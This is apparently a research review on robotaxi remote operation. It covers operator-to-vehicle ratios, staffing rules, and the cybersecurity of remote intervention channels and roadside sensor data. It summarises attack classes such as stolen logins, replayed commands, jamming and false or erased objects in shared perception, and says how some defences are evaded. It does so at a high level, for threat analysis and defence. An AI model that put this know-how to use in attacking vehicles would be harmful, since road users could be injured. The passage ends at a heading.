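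Some Waymo cars got stuck in gridlock on 4 July 2026 and their batteries failed (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*). On 18 November, the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars stalled on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to the online incident register The Machine Record (*Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). There is no evidence of an operator shortage in either case, and a remote operator can do little for a car with a flat battery or deep water in front of it.

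### Ratios in research

Researchers have proposed very different ratios. Grabbe and colleagues describe an estimate by Goodall that fewer than 400 remote operators could replace 3.9 million Uber drivers, or nearly 10,000 drivers each. Goodall used a queueing model and required that vehicles be left without a free operator less often than human drivers become medically incapacitated. The estimate assumes one takeover per 17,847 km, Waymo's reported rate, and one to ten minutes per request. That rate probably leaves out most requests for advice, and the model can't represent a blackout if it treats requests as independent. Waymo actually has about one agent on duty for every 43 vehicles, which is more than 200 times as many agents per vehicle as in Goodall's estimate.

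The companies Ottopia and Einride assume ten vehicles per operator. Grabbe and colleagues used this as the upper limit in their model, which simulates automated shuttles on an hour-long urban trip. They used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which describes a system as a set of linked activities and traces how variation in one affects the others. For example, if an operator takes longer over one request, the next shuttle stands still for longer and slows the traffic around it.

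The model covers one, five or ten shuttles per operator and three rates of requests, with or without a dispatcher who monitors the shuttles and assigns requests to the operator. Grabbe and colleagues simulated each of the 18 combinations 1,000 times. They counted a combination as feasible if workload stayed between 30% and 70% for the hour, because earlier research links lower and higher levels to worse performance.

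The request rates come from interviews with seven experts, since no data were available. At the middle rate, each shuttle needs remote assistance four times an hour and remote driving once, so ten shuttles produce 40 requests for assistance and ten for remote driving. The shortest handling times in the model are one minute for assistance and two for remote driving, excluding the minute a shuttle takes to stop. Even at those speeds, the requests would fill the operator's whole hour. At the lowest rate, which is half as high, one operator could support ten shuttles if they always handled requests quickly.

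Waymo's ratio of 43 vehicles per agent works only if its cars request help far less often than these experts supposed, or if its agents answer much faster, and either is plausible. The model also assigns each operator a fixed group of vehicles, which makes waits longer than if operators shared one pool. But it leaves out operator errors, passenger emergencies and communication with passengers, all of which would add work.

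Operator errors can matter as much as speed. Grabbe and colleagues use human error rates from an established handbook to estimate that operators would make errors 1% to 30% of the time when choosing between alternative paths or intervening in a manoeuvre. They expect errors to be more likely under time pressure. A wrong answer may also lead to another request, so errors in an overloaded control centre could add to its workload. Grabbe and colleagues conclude that there is not yet a valid answer to how many vehicles one operator can reliably supervise.

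### Ratios in law

China's transport ministry set an explicit limit in guidelines issued in November 2023. Fully driverless taxis may use remote safety staff if local authorities approve, with at least one person for every three vehicles, according to the state newspaper Global Times. The title of CSET's English translation, *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles*, indicates that the ministry issued the guidelines on a trial basis.

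Chinese companies nevertheless report much higher ratios. WeRide claimed 40 vehicles per operator for 2025, up from ten a year earlier, and Pony.ai is at 20, according to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026). WeRide's ratio in Saudi Arabia is only three. It is unclear how the higher figures fit with the Chinese guideline. The companies may be counting only staff who answer requests, while the guideline covers everyone responsible for remote safety. Alternatively, local authorities may apply the guideline loosely.

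Published ratios are hard to compare because the number of operators on duty can be mistaken for the number employed. Waymo has 70 remote operators on duty at any time, though KQED writes that it "employs" 70. Staffing 70 desks around the clock takes nearly 300 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Waymo's 43 vehicles per operator on duty would then be about ten per operator employed.

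A legal ratio of vehicles to operators is easy to check, and it prevents a company from cutting staff to almost nothing. But it applies equally to a vehicle that needs help ten times an hour and one that needs it once a week. It may also give the company less reason to improve its software, if reducing requests for help does not let it employ fewer people.

In addition to the ratio proposed in SB 1246, California has set limits on response times. KQED reports that a 2024 law, AB 1777, required companies to have a telephone line by July 2026 on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. According to Jacobs, in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, new state rules also require companies to be able to move vehicles out of a designated emergency area within two minutes of an instruction. These limits address an ambulance crew's needs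 more directly than a ratio does. However, neither limits how long a car may wait at a dark junction for an operator to answer its request, so a company could meet the 30-second rule by moving staff from answering cars' requests to answering the telephone.

### What each remedy gives up

One remedy is to add operators. In the invented example with doubled requests, 100 operators would barely keep up, and 110 would keep waits short. On an ordinary day, however, the 110 would be busy only 45% of the time, which is expensive and may leave them bored. Reserve staff cost less but arrive late. If 40 of the 110 were reserves who logged in 20 minutes after the surge began, 600 requests would already be waiting, and clearing them would take the full team an hour.

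Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Philip Koopman also want additional permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. At the March hearing, Jain said that Waymo could add remote assistants as demand required. His colleague Sam Cooper could not say how many staff the company had added for surges.

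Priority rules are cheaper. If the most urgent tenth of requests went straight to the front in the same example, they would hardly wait at all. The total work would stay the same, so after 20 minutes about 600 other requests would still be waiting, and the newest of them would wait ten minutes instead of 8.6. This is a good trade if the software can identify the urgent requests. However, a car may not detect an ambulance stuck three vehicles behind it, and the hotline that could pass on this information needs staff too. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays escalate beyond what the shortage of staff alone would cause. He is speculating about San Francisco, based on a weakness he has observed across the industry. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a triage system.

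Reducing confirmations, as Waymo has done for blackouts, removes work instead of rearranging it. It also removes a human check at junctions where drivers may be confused and pedestrians hard to see. How much this reduces safety depends on how often agents used to tell a car to wait when it was ready to go. If they almost always approved, the check mostly caused delay. Waymo has not published that figure. It says its cars correctly recognised dark signals in the vast majority of situations, but crossing safely requires more than recognising the signal.

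A car could also park by itself if no answer came within, say, a minute. This would make waiting much less harmful to other road users, though it would not shorten the queue. Smith goes further and questions whether a system that pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, should count as SAE level 4, the level at which the ADS needs no human fallback within its design limits. But parking would end the passenger's trip early, perhaps on an unlit street, and the car would need a free space it could reach without crossing another dark junction. With hundreds of cars looking for a space at the same time, some would not find one.

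A company can also withdraw its cars as soon as requests begin to rise, before a queue forms. Waymo's new alert makes this easier, but an alert set to trigger early will cause some unnecessary suspensions. Suspending service also takes away transport when people may need it most. The December blackout disrupted several underground stations and temporarily halted trains under the bay, so Waymo's suspension left people with one fewer way to get home.

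## How does remote intervention expose a vehicle to attack?

Carmakers have protected vehicles from hackers largely by limiting or refusing safety-critical input from outside, but a vehicle that takes instructions from a control centre has to accept such input. Stuttard, Forrest and colleagues (2022) describe this conflict in *Review of cyber security best practices for inclusion in CAV safety cases*, a study for the British remote-driving project ENCODE. An attacker could target any link in the chain that carries an operator's instructions, from the modem in the vehicle to the employee in the control centre.

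### From the vehicle to the operator

Stuttard and colleagues sort the threats with a checklist called STRIDE, which stands for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining more authority than one should have).

Inside the vehicle, small computers that control functions such as the engine and brakes exchange messages over a shared network, often a CAN bus. Malicious software on this network could alter a command after the modem has received it correctly. Stuttard and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers found the password of a Renault Twizy, a very small electric car, by trying many possibilities. They could then remotely brake the car, change its gear and move it forwards or backwards. An attacker could also transmit false satellite positioning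 signals, making the operator see the vehicle in the wrong place. Physical tampering is a particular worry for robotaxis, because strangers ride in them with no employee on board.

An attacker may read, alter or block messages on the network, or resend old ones. *On The Road To Security Risk Management in Vehicle Teleoperation Scenarios* (Ndifuna, 2025) examines interception, replayed 5G messages and a software flaw in routers. Each could affect the connection to the vehicle, the data it sends and the commands it receives. For example, a replayed stop command could halt a car for no reason. In an interview with the ENCODE team, an academic called jamming, which blocks messages with radio noise, the easiest attack.

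An attacker who alters the operator's video can endanger people without sending the vehicle anything. If the screen shows an empty lane where a cyclist is waiting, an honest operator with a valid login will send the harmful approval.

The company's servers are probably the most valuable target, because they communicate with every vehicle in the fleet. An intruder there could pose as the control centre, copy camera footage or distribute harmful software as an update. *Cybersecurity risk analysis of an automated driving system* (2023), a study of driverless trucks supervised from a control centre, rates several outcomes as high-impact, including disclosure of video, dangerous manoeuvres, loss of the ADS while the truck is moving and activation of the ADS outside its ODD.

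An intruder on an operator's workstation gains that operator's permissions, and the vehicle may be unable to distinguish the intruder's commands from the operator's. Employees can also misuse their own permissions or deny having sent a command, and a company can disprove such a denial only with reliable logs. An attacker can also telephone remote assistance and pose as a first responder. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) notes that many incidents with failing vehicles required first responders to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand. Staff who answer these calls need a way to recognise an impostor.

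Published analyses differ greatly in how many threats they list. The truck study lists more than 200 threat scenarios, which lead to 65 significant risks if the company has no protections. *On Security Risk Management for Teleoperated Driving Systems* (Affia-Jomants, Matulevičius and colleagues, 2025) lists 32 threats to remotely driven vehicles. These totals depend heavily on how finely the analysts divide the threats, so they do not show which system is less secure. Affia-Jomants and colleagues also ran a separate analysis tool, which found 18 of their 32 threats and three that they had missed, so a company would be unwise to rely on a single list.

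### New ways in and more harmful commands

Widening the scope of remote intervention can increase the security risk in two ways. A new interface, such as a tablet app for field staff, gives attackers another way in. A new command on an existing interface, such as one that opens the doors from the same workstation, lets an intruder do more harm.

Stuttard and colleagues expect remote monitoring, assistance and driving to be similarly vulnerable to attack, but with consequences that differ in severity. They give this as a reason for covering all three in their study, so it is an assumption rather than a finding. Similar vulnerability is plausible if all three use the same modem, network and servers.

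The two effects overlap. A new command needs software to interpret it, and that software may contain a flaw. A channel that can steer vehicles may also attract more capable attackers than one that can only approve a path. A connected traffic light adds both an interface and a command.

The harm from a breach depends on the function and on how many vehicles the attacker can reach.

| Breached function | One vehicle | Whole fleet |
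|---|---|---|
| Approving a path | A bad approval, which the ADS may still refuse | Many bad approvals, but only for vehicles that have proposed a path |
| Ordering a stop | A blocked lane, possibly a collision from behind | Blocked roads across a city |
| Remote driving | A collision, if the vehicle accepts the commands | Several collisions, depending on how many vehicles the attacker can steer at once |

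An attacker who breaches the approval function has to wait until a car proposes a path and cannot choose where that path goes, whereas one who breaches remote driving can choose when to move the car and in which direction. Tesla's limits on speed and access would reduce the harm if the car itself enforces them.

The order to stop may be the most disruptive of the three commands for a whole fleet. Steering needs continuous attention, so without special software one person can steer only one car at a time, but a server can send the same stop order to every vehicle at once. The Apollo Go stoppage in Wuhan, which police blamed on a system failure, illustrates the possible effect.

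A company could limit how many vehicles one account can stop per minute. But it may need to stop the whole fleet quickly if it discovers a dangerous software fault, so it would need a way to lift the limit, perhaps with the agreement of two senior employees.

### A threat analysis of remote release

ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, sets out how to carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) explains its main terms:

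- An item is a component, or a set of components, that performs a function of the vehicle.
- A damage scenario is a harmful outcome that affects a road user.
- A threat scenario is a set of actions that could lead to that outcome.
- An attack path is a way of carrying out the threat.

According to *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023), a risk assessment starts with the assets, meaning anything that has value or contributes to value, and ends with a decision on how to treat each risk. Analysts rate each risk from 1 to 5 by combining its impact with the feasibility of the attack.

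*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) lists the factors behind the feasibility and impact ratings. Feasibility depends on the time, expertise and equipment an attack requires, how much the attacker must know about the item, and the window of opportunity. Impact covers safety, money, operations and privacy.

One example is the function that releases a robotaxi after a stop. Dirt has covered a front sensor and the car has stopped, and it will set off only after an operator confirms that the way is clear. A firefighter is kneeling by the bumper, where the other sensors give a poor view. The main assets are the release message and the video the operator relies on. The damage scenarios are that the car injures the firefighter or that it remains stopped and blocks the road.

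The ratings below are invented for this example and use the standard's sample risk matrix. In that matrix, a severe impact gives a risk of 5 at high feasibility, 4 at medium, 3 at low and 2 at very low. A moderate impact gives 3 at high feasibility and 2 at medium.

| Threat | Feasibility | Impact | Risk | Treatment | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder releases the car with a stolen login | High | Severe | 5 | A second login check; access only to cars assigned to that operator | 3 |
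| An attacker replays an old release message | Medium | Severe | 4 | A unique number for each request, valid once | 2 |
| Altered video misleads the operator | Low | Severe | 3 | Checks on the origin and age of the video | 2 |
| Jamming blocks the release | High | Moderate | 3 | A second network; field staff nearby | 2 |

The stolen-login attack gets a high feasibility rating because the attacker needs little time, no special equipment and almost no knowledge of the car. The window of opportunity is narrow for any one car because the function works only after a stop, but in a fleet of thousands, some car is probably waiting for release at most times of day.

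The treatments in the table reduce the risks. A company can also avoid a risk, share it (for example through insurance) or accept it. To avoid the first three risks, the company could end remote release and send a technician to clean the sensor and check around the car. The road would then stay blocked until the technician arrived, which is the delay that remote intervention is meant to prevent.

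The rating scale does not separate a severe attack on one car from the same attack on a fleet. One injured firefighter already gives the stolen login the highest safety impact rating, severe, so the matrix would still give a risk of 5 if the intruder released 100 cars. A company therefore needs to assess fleet-wide attacks separately, or it may overlook the benefit of limiting each login to a few cars.

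Benyahya, Collen and colleagues argue in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that existing threat analysis methods suit conventional vehicles and neglect the absence of human control. The release example supports their argument, because a driver could brake if an ordinary car moved off by mistake, but a robotaxi may have nobody on board to do so.

The US transport department's Volpe Center applied ISO/SAE 21434 to a hypothetical system in which remote staff place waypoints for driverless trucks. Its report, *Managing Cybersecurity for Automated Vehicles* (2026), lists more than 90 threat scenarios and 24 possible protective measures, including secure communications, authenticated access, better-protected workstations and ways to keep the command channel working during an attack. The system has this much to protect even though the ADS keeps control of the truck and the operator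 only advises it.

### ENCODE's findings on remote driving

The ENCODE project developed vehicles that could switch between a driver on board, an ADS and a remote driver. The company StreetDrone led the work, with partners including the transport research company TRL and Coventry University. According to ANGOKA (2022), the cybersecurity partner, the project ran two Nissan vans in London and Oxford from a control hub in Oxford.

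ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a safety driver in the van first "armed" remote driving, and the remote driver then had seven seconds to request control. A remote attacker could not have completed this handover without the safety driver. A robotaxi with nobody on board lacks that protection, so its own software has to decide when to grant control.

For the security study, Stuttard and colleagues reviewed published research and interviewed nine people, including vehicle developers, security specialists, an insurer and officials. Encryption, authentication and intrusion detection were among the protections that appeared most often in the literature. The team treated frequent mention as a sign of good practice, but it does not show that a measure is effective.

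In the interviews, one academic's biggest concern was "failure at scale", a flaw that affects many vehicles in a fleet at once, though the academic thought good engineering should prevent it. A security specialist complained that developers test new systems for mechanical safety but are only beginning to test their digital safety. Some vehicle developers worried more about people with physical access to the vehicle than about remote attacks.

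Several interviewees also warned against responding to every attack with the same minimal risk manoeuvre. In one example, a hacker opens the windows of a car in the outer lane of a motorway while it is raining. Stopping there would be far more dangerous than letting the passengers get wet. An attacker who knows that the vehicle always stops when attacked could also attack it just to make it stop.

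Interviewees disagreed on whether the industry needs more rules. One developer wanted more guidance on remote operation, while another complained of "standard mania". The team held only nine interviews and searched them for general themes rather than analysing them in depth, so the study cannot show how common these views are. It identifies problems worth testing but does not measure how often attacks on remote driving succeed.

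### Access through company servers

The best evidence that attackers could reach vehicles through company servers comes from ordinary cars and buses. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by EU member states, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, collects many of the documented cases.

In the most recent case of this kind, in 2025, Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area, tested electric buses and found an undisclosed function through which the manufacturer could stop a bus remotely or make it unusable. The assessment does not mention steering. No outsider had broken in, but anyone who took over the manufacturer's systems might have been able to use the function too.

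In 2024 a security researcher showed that an attacker who knew only a Kia car's licence plate number could use the company's website or phone app to find the car, unlock it, start the engine or disable the starter. The NIS Cooperation Group does not list steering or braking among the functions an attacker could control.

Two years earlier, researchers had found similar weaknesses, including leaked cloud credentials and poorly configured accounts, at a wide range of manufacturers. The assessment describes the result as manipulation of "vehicle control systems", but that category includes engine control and braking, so the term does not show that anyone could have steered the cars.

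In 2015, researchers remotely manipulated a car's steering, brakes and transmission, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The researchers got in through the car's own communication system, so the case does not show that an attacker could gain the same control through company servers.

These cases show that a weakness in company systems can expose many vehicles at once, but they provide much less evidence that an attacker could use those systems to drive one. Outside researchers' demonstrations, incidents involving servers have mainly been thefts or accidental losses of data, according to the NIS Cooperation Group. None of the cases above involved a robotaxi's remote intervention channel. That channel may be better protected than a phone app for car owners, but its commands can have more serious consequences than unlocking a door.

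### What each protection leaves open

Authentication checks who sent a message. In the version that Stuttard and colleagues describe, the sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message. The vehicle repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ, so an outsider cannot forge a command or alter one unnoticed. But the check would not catch a command from a hijacked workstation or an honest operator's mistake, because both would carry a valid code.

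Encryption makes messages unreadable to anyone without the key. It protects passengers' privacy and camera footage, but an intruder on the server or workstation may see the data after it is decrypted. Stuttard and colleagues, citing an earlier paper, also call encryption effective against jamming, but this is doubtful because encryption cannot stop radio noise from drowning out a signal.

Even standard protections may be missing. The NIS Cooperation Group cites a study that found only 12% of 235 public fast-charging systems in four European countries used Transport Layer Security, the usual protocol for secure internet connections.

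Replay protection lets the vehicle recognise old messages. A common method is to time-stamp each message and reject any older than a set limit. With a limit of 100 milliseconds, latency alone would cause a car to reject most genuine commands from Waymo's overseas centres. With a limit of several seconds, an attacker could repeat a message within that time, unless each message also has a number that the vehicle accepts only once. Even then, an attacker might hold back the original message and deliver it late, but still within the limit.

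Limited credentials restrict each account to the commands and vehicles that its user needs. Waymo's certificates for agents already restrict commands, but they make the specialists' accounts more attractive to thieves. Limited credentials also do little to stop a specialist from misusing their own access.

Network separation keeps less critical systems, such as the entertainment screen, away from those that control driving, but it is not always enough. In 2023, researchers started from a Tesla Model 3's Bluetooth connection and got past the security gateway to the networks inside the car. Remote intervention also requires a deliberate opening in this separation, because the operator's instructions must reach the ADS. A company can keep the opening small by allowing only a short list of commands through it, but each addition to the operator's scope lengthens the list.

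Intrusion detection can alert staff to an attack that gets through these defences, but somebody then has to decide how to respond. An alert would also add to the workload of an operator who is already helping a vehicle.

An academic in the ENCODE interviews warned that too many security measures may slow a system that has to respond quickly. This is a serious problem for remote driving, where each steering command has to arrive promptly, but an extra second of checking hardly matters when an operator releases a stopped car. Companies can therefore protect less urgent commands more thoroughly, which is a security argument for remote assistance over remote driving.

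### What UN Regulation 155 requires

UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system throughout a vehicle's life. They must assess threats, put protections in place, monitor for new attacks, plan for incidents and manage supplier risks. EU authorities will not approve a new type of vehicle without this system. According to the NIS Cooperation Group, the system must cover the manufacturer's servers and cloud services as well as the vehicle. A companion rule, UN Regulation 156, requires secure software updates.

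The group identified 107 risks to connected and automated vehicles and ranked 14 of them highest. It concludes that the approval rules address many of the 14 if manufacturers implement the rules properly. The main gap concerns the manufacturer, which already has legitimate access to its vehicles, so a government that pressured it could bypass many of the required controls. The manufacturer also checks the content of its own updates, and the group considers the rules inadequate against deliberately harmful updates. The European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026) recommends measures to overcome dependence on high-risk suppliers.

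The regulation places its duties on manufacturers, but a bus company or robotaxi operator may run the control centre. The manufacturer can require secure workstations by contract, but it may have little influence over whom the operator hires or how quickly the operator cancels a departing employee's login. The safety demonstration for the whole transport system would be a better place to check these arrangements.

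The United States does not use UN type-approval, so Regulation 155 does not bind robotaxi companies there.

### Operators overseas

The American dispute over foreign operators is partly about security. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that Senator Markey called Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines "unacceptable" and a potential safety and security risk. Tesla told the California Public Utilities Commission that American support staff are less vulnerable to cybersecurity threats and have better network connections. Representative Earl Carter asked the transport secretary to investigate the use of foreign operators.

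Waymo replied that it trains its overseas agents in American road law, which addresses concerns about their driving knowledge but not about security. The restrictions on agents' accounts and Waymo's practice of keeping the most complex tasks in the United States are more relevant defences. An intruder with a Philippine agent's login should therefore be able to do less than one with a specialist's.

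The public exchange contains no figures on break-ins, stolen logins or misuse by staff for comparing American and foreign centres. Tesla also competes with Waymo, so its claim needs independent support. Waymo's evidence is limited too, because TÜV SÜD's visit confirmed that one centre follows industry guidance on remote assistance but was not a test by specialists hired to try to break in.

Where remote staff work probably matters less for attacks by outsiders than for attacks by insiders. Someone with a stolen login can use it from any country if the company's systems allow it, and encryption works equally well at any distance. But a dishonest employee abroad is harder to investigate, because American police would need help from the local authorities. A foreign government could also put pressure on staff or their employer. The NIS Cooperation Group treats this as a serious danger with suppliers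 in hostile countries, but the concern applies less strongly to the Philippines, which is a US ally.

Requiring all operators to work in the United States would remove the risk of foreign pressure on a centre and make investigations easier. It would not protect an American centre from a stolen login or a dishonest employee. Independent attempts to break into American and foreign centres, using the same methods, would show whether the foreign ones are easier to attack.

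## What do connections to roadside infrastructure add?

An automated vehicle can also receive data from roadside equipment and from other vehicles. *Remote management* (Barbier, 2024), a presentation on the French transport operator Keolis, described plans for small self-driving buses in the centre of Châteauroux, France. The buses would connect to traffic lights, other infrastructure and priority vehicles. Keolis planned to start the service in 2026–2027 and to use its experience of automated metro control centres to limit operators' cognitive overload.

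Connections to roadside infrastructure can alert a vehicle that a light is about to change or that a cyclist is hidden behind a lorry. But the vehicle can't always check this information with its own sensors, especially when a cyclist is hidden from them.

### Four kinds of connection

DGITM's list of devices that an ADS may rely on includes connected lights, roadside vision equipment and controls for access to reserved lanes or sites. DGITM discusses messages from emergency vehicles separately. The table shows typical contents and owners, which vary from place to place.

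| Connection | What the ADS receives | What the operator might change | Who usually runs the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected traffic light | The current colour, often with the time of the next change | Block the data; in some designs, hold a colour | City or road authority |
| Roadside cameras and lidar | Positions and types of nearby road users | Disconnect a sensor or switch to another source | Road authority or transport company |
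| Access gate or reserved lane | Whether the way is open and the vehicle may enter | Open or close the access | Manager of the road, car park or transport hub |
| Message from an emergency vehicle | Its presence, and sometimes a request to give way | Approve or order a manoeuvre in response | Police, fire or ambulance service |

A traffic light's broadcast adds a countdown to the next change, which a vehicle's camera can't predict. It also includes the current colour, which the camera can usually see already. In a power cut like San Francisco's, the broadcast would probably fail along with the lamps unless the transmitter had a battery.

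A vehicle can more easily check a message about access to a site than one about access to a lane. If a car park wrongly reports that its barrier is open, the vehicle's sensors should still detect the closed barrier. A reserved lane may look the same whether it is open or closed, so the vehicle has less to check the message against.

According to DGITM, when an emergency vehicle sends a message, the ADS can either interpret it alone or ask the operator to approve or choose a manoeuvre. Interpreting it alone is faster and adds no work for the operator. An operator who is asked might notice a false message, but every robotaxi near a passing fire engine might then request help at once.

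### What roadside sensors can see

Sensors mounted high above a junction can detect people before a driver can see them, as *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) explains. Some of the best real-world measurements come from a roundabout at the University of Waterloo in Canada. *CoInfra* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of 14 roadside units on light poles, eight of which cover the roundabout. Each unit has two cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

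Ning and colleagues ran an automated shuttle through the roundabout and counted the laser points that fell on each nearby road user. They treated a pedestrian or cyclist as visible if at least 10 points fell on them, and a vehicle if at least 30 did. They then calculated how often all relevant road users were visible at once, first with the shuttle's lidar alone and then with the roadside lidars added.

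| Situation | Everyone relevant visible: shuttle's lidar alone | With roadside lidars |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle entering; people waiting to cross | 96.3% | 100% |
| Shuttle in the roundabout; people crossing | 75.8% | 99.6% |
| Shuttle in the roundabout; people waiting to cross | 33.0% | 85.9% |
| Shuttle in the roundabout; vehicles entering | 46.1% | 100% |
| Shuttle entering or in the roundabout; all people within 30 metres | 42.7% | 77.3% |

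The roadside units added little while the shuttle was entering the roundabout but a lot once it was inside. Even with the units, at least one pedestrian or cyclist within 30 metres had too few laser points in 23% of the moments studied.

Software may still miss a person even when enough laser points land on them. In a separate test on data from the roadside units, Ning and colleagues' best detection software had an average precision of 0.995 for cars and trucks but 0.618 for pedestrians and cyclists. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and falls when software misses objects or reports ones that don't exist. For pedestrians and cyclists, it was 0.654 in sunshine and 0.585 in heavy snow. The shuttle ran only in clear weather, and Ning and colleagues did not test whether the extra information made it drive more safely.

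The mobile network was fast enough for short messages. Their average delay was about 30 milliseconds, and fewer than 0.5% took more than 100 milliseconds, even when the network was busy in bad weather. Sending raw images from every unit was impractical, so the deployed system sends lists of detected objects. This may leave a remote operator without video from the roadside camera.

*CarlaNCAP* (2025) estimates how many collisions roadside units could prevent, using simulated versions of scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme. In one scenario with a turning car and a pedestrian, roadside units prevented up to 75% of accidents, about 50 percentage points more than the car's own sensors. But a unit that points the wrong way could add almost nothing. In two scenarios with a turning car and a cyclist, most single units prevented only 0% to 25% of accidents, compared with 33%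 for the car's own sensors. The units' cameras faced the incoming roads and the middle of the junction, which left the approaching car largely in a blind spot.

*ITS Fairy* (2026) describes a simulation that isolates the benefit of roadside help by running the same collision-avoidance software with and without it, at merges and crossroads where buildings block vehicles' sensors. A similar comparison on real roads would be more useful, but *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) notes that most studies of cooperative driving at junctions rely on simulation or recorded data and few include real-world experiments. The Waterloo results are good evidence of better visibility at one roundabout, but they don't show how many crashes roadside sensors would prevent in a commercial service.

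### Erased, shifted and invented objects

In shared perception, a vehicle's software merges data from its own sensors with data from roadside units or other vehicles. An attacker who controls one of these sources can try to alter the merged data. Researchers have tested such attacks in simulation and on recordings of real traffic, but none of the studies below involved attacking a vehicle on the road.

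Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, tested attacks meant to make objects disappear on five designs for merging data from different kinds of sensors. Some of the tests used V2X-Real, a set of recordings from two vehicles and two roadside units. Objects that only the compromised source could detect disappeared 80% to 100% of the time, which is unsurprising because that source could have left them out of its data.

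More worryingly, the simulated attack also erased 39% to 51% of the objects that only the victim vehicle's own lidar had detected, in two of the five designs. False roadside data can therefore hide a car that the vehicle's own sensors have detected.

In the V2X-Real tests that paired a vehicle's lidar with a roadside lidar, the attack by Wang and colleagues lowered one design's detection score from 0.744 to 0.290. Removing the targeted source's data before the attack changed the scores by no more than 0.011. On these recordings, the additional source added almost nothing to the average score when it worked properly but could lower it sharply when compromised. The score of another design, which converts shared data into a fixed set of codes, fell only from 0.746 to 0.709 under attack.

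Smaller changes can also be dangerous. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) shifted the apparent position of a nearby vehicle by up to half a metre at a time. Several such shifts could make the attacked vehicle's software predict that the nearby vehicle was about to change lanes.

The attack was then tested in a simulation in which the victim vehicle reacted to what it perceived. It braked needlessly on a clear road in nine of 12 runs, losing 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed, within a second. In another ten runs, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane and the attack made it appear out of the way. The victim braked late in four of them. With so few runs, these rates could easily change in a larger test. The attacker in this study was another vehicle, but a compromised roadside unit could probably send the same kind of false data.

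An attacker can also invent objects. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) finds that this works better than erasing real ones, because there are more places to put a false object than real objects to remove.

Such attacks used to be too slow for moving traffic, where a vehicle typically merges new data ten times a second. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) compares an older attack, which took between one and five seconds to compute, with a version that takes about 54 milliseconds. On one simulated dataset, the faster version lowered the detection score from 0.91 to 0.61. Wang and colleagues' attack takes about two milliseconds on a computer small enough to fit in a vehicle, so computing time is no longer much of an obstacle.

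### How well defences work

Many defences look for a source that disagrees with the others. ROBOSAC, for example, tries different groups of sources until their results agree and leaves out the rest. The faster attack in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* evaded ROBOSAC in at least 96% of simulated cases. Another defence, CAD, has vehicles exchange detailed maps of free and occupied space. It outperformed other defences in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, but in Zhang and colleagues' driving scenarios it caught only 5% to 13% of half-metre shifts in a car's apparent position. A car shifted by that distance still overlaps most of the space it really occupies.

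Zhang and colleagues propose PoseGuard, which checks the data around each object that matters for the vehicle's next move. In the same scenarios it detected 58% to 84% of attacks on simulated data but only about half on real recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If that rate applied to every check and the vehicle made ten checks a second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. The software would have to combine evidence over time before it disconnected a sensor or alerted an operator.

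PoseGuard detects attacks mainly because the attacker amplifies the false data to outweigh honest sources. In single-frame tests, it detected only 9% to 15% of unamplified attacks, but these attacks also succeeded less often. Even an imperfect defence therefore forces the attacker to choose between a strong attack and a good chance of avoiding detection.

### False messages and jamming

Some traffic signals use messages from approaching vehicles to decide how long a light stays green. An attacker could report vehicles that don't exist and keep the light green for an empty road. *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing* (2024) cites two papers from 2018 on false data in traffic signal control. Such an attack would probably cause congestion rather than a collision, because signal controllers normally have separate protection against showing green to conflicting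 traffic.

If the signal sends a false green message while the light is red, a vehicle that relies on the message could enter the junction against crossing traffic. The vehicle's camera can prevent this if it has a clear view of the light and the ADS gives the camera's reading priority over the message.

More recent research examines how false messages affect driving. An early public dataset, VeReMi, covered five attacks in which vehicles reported false positions. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes a simulation that has 76 configurable attack profiles and records how a false message changes a vehicle's movement and how that vehicle then affects others. These effects matter because a detector may miss a harmless false message and catch a dangerous one too late.

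Jamming removes data instead of falsifying it, and its effect depends heavily on location. In Wang and colleagues' recordings, losing the additional source would hardly have changed the average detection score. At the Waterloo roundabout, losing every roadside unit would have meant that all entering vehicles were visible only 46% of the time, down from 100%. The Waterloo units run on solar panels and batteries, so they could keep working through a power cut, but they would still lose their connection if the mobile network failed or was jammed.

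### Why a valid signature is not enough

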